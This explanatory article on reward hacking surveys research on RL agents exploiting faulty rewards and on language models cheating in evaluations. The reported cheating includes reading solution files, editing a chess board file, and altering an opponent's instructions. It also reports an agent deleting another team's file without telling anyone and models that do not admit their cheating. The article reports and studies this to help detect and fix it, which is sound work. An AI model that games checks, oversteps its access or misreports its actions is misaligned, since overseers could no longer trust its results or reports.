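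The designers could have caught the problem at version 2, before either measure fell, by watching the highest-scoring attempts. The top two both circle the bay ten times. A random sample of ten attempts would have had an 81 percent chance of missing both. High-scoring attempts are worth watching because training makes them more common.

At this point the designers should stop and repair the reward, for example by giving 1 point for finishing and subtracting 0.001 per step. They could resume from version 2, which usually finishes. Version 5 would be a bad starting point because it never leaves the bay, so it would rarely finish and receive the new reward. If they can't repair the reward, they can keep version 2 as it is. Choosing among five saved versions optimizes the second measure only slightly. If the designers added that measure to the reward, the agent would optimize it during training,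 and they would need another measure to check for reward hacking.

Nobody can watch every attempt in a large training run. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Each of their detectors did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to detect reward hacking in recordings of language models working at a computer terminal. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest attempts, it caught 83 percent of the hacks, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a large language model read each recording. But if 200 of 10,000 attempts were hacks, it would flag 166 of them along with 490 honest attempts, so only about one in four flagged attempts would be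 a hack.

The network relied mostly on what the agents wrote about their reasoning. When the researchers removed this text, the network caught only 9 percent of the hacks, and a new network trained without the text caught 23 percent. The hacks came from agents told to cheat, and another model had edited the recordings to hide this. A network trained on them may do worse on agents that cheat unprompted and explain themselves less openly.

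### Problems that a second measure can miss

Neither measure would detect the hole in the simulated harbour wall. A boat that slips through it gets the highest return under the maze rule and, with 195 steps left, the best result on the second measure. But the real course takes at least 100 steps to finish. Designers can catch some simulator faults by working out the best possible result in advance and investigating any attempt that beats it.

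Not every simulator fault produces an impossible result. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and not shooting, and some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, so it survived without flying. The game's own score would have revealed this, because a stationary plane doesn't reach any checkpoints. Pan and colleagues also mention a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, where the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever when nothing penalized them for leaving the play area, which someone could notice by watching a single game.

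An agent that has learned the wrong goal can be harder to detect, because it behaves correctly during training. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which ran past the coin in the video game CoinRun, had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. No measure taken on those levels could have distinguished an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to reach the right-hand wall.

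The same researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it for opening chests but not for collecting keys. The training maze had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In a maze with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way, before opening the last chest, to collect keys it could never use.

To find such faults, a designer can list what stayed the same throughout training, such as the coin's position or the ratio of keys to chests, and test the agent with each of these changed. The designer can then fix the faults by varying the same features during training. In CoinRun, the agent ignored the coin less often as researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels.

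### How often language models cheat

Cheating can also inflate scores when developers test a finished language model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the file that contained the answer.

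How evaluators count cheating can change a result enough to make it useless. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a result of about 11.3 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate can exceed 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

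Auditing attempts by hand is slow, so Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games. Models played the games with access to a small set of files. In some games, one file contained the solution or the game's code had a bug. In two-player games, the files let a model read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program recorded each time a model used one of these opportunities, so nobody had to judge whether it had done so. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to programming and other terminal tasks.

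Models generally cheated more as the games got harder. In a series of Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. But how often a model cheated in one way was a poor predictor of how often it cheated in another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28 percent of trials, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of trials and altered them in only 6 percent. A developer could plant similar traps in training tasks to detect cheating, but would need several kinds.

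Other tests look for cheating without planting opportunities for it. Thaman (2026) gave models tasks with several steps and natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search for cheating in its cybersecurity tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*), and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists each model's rate. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

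| Test | Number of models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| AISI | 5 | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% | 62.8% |

The rows aren't comparable because each test has its own tasks and definition of cheating. Within Gray Swan's test, cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

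These figures show that a very capable model can have a low rate of cheating, at least on tasks like Gray Swan's. AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed the differences largely to how developers train each model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pan's results, because Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the same faulty reward, while AI companies use different rewards and can repair them between models. Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models also shows that training matters, since the one trained with more reinforcement learning cheated more.

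Cheating during training may also affect more than the task being trained. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If this holds generally, developers have a reason to fix a faulty reward before a model learns to exploit it, because fixing it later may not undo what the model has learned.

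Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### Ambiguous instructions

Some apparent reward hacking may come from a model misunderstanding its task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Most people would call this cheating, since an instruction to win at chess normally means winning by the rules. But someone who knows that the opponent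 is unbeatable and has access to the files might reasonably take the task for a hacking puzzle.

The same doubt applies to planted opportunities. In the basic version of the games Roth and colleagues used, the instructions gave only the rules. A model counted as cheating if it opened the files it had been given and found the solution, although nobody had told it not to look. AISI likewise thinks models may sometimes describe their cheating as allowed because they have misunderstood the task.

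One way to test this explanation is to make the instructions clear. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not search for solutions, then listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Misunderstanding could therefore explain up to about three quarters of the original cases, but probably fewer, because the warning may also have deterred models that had understood the task. Misunderstanding can't easily explain the rest. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with added instructions than without them. Roth and colleagues also found that an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't end it.

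A test of a model's honesty should therefore report the rate of reward hacking with and without an explicit ban. Whether the model first edited the board by mistake matters less to someone designing a reward. If the verifier accepts an edited board as a win, training will make editing more common either way. Clearer instructions may delay this, but the verifier must also reject the edited board.
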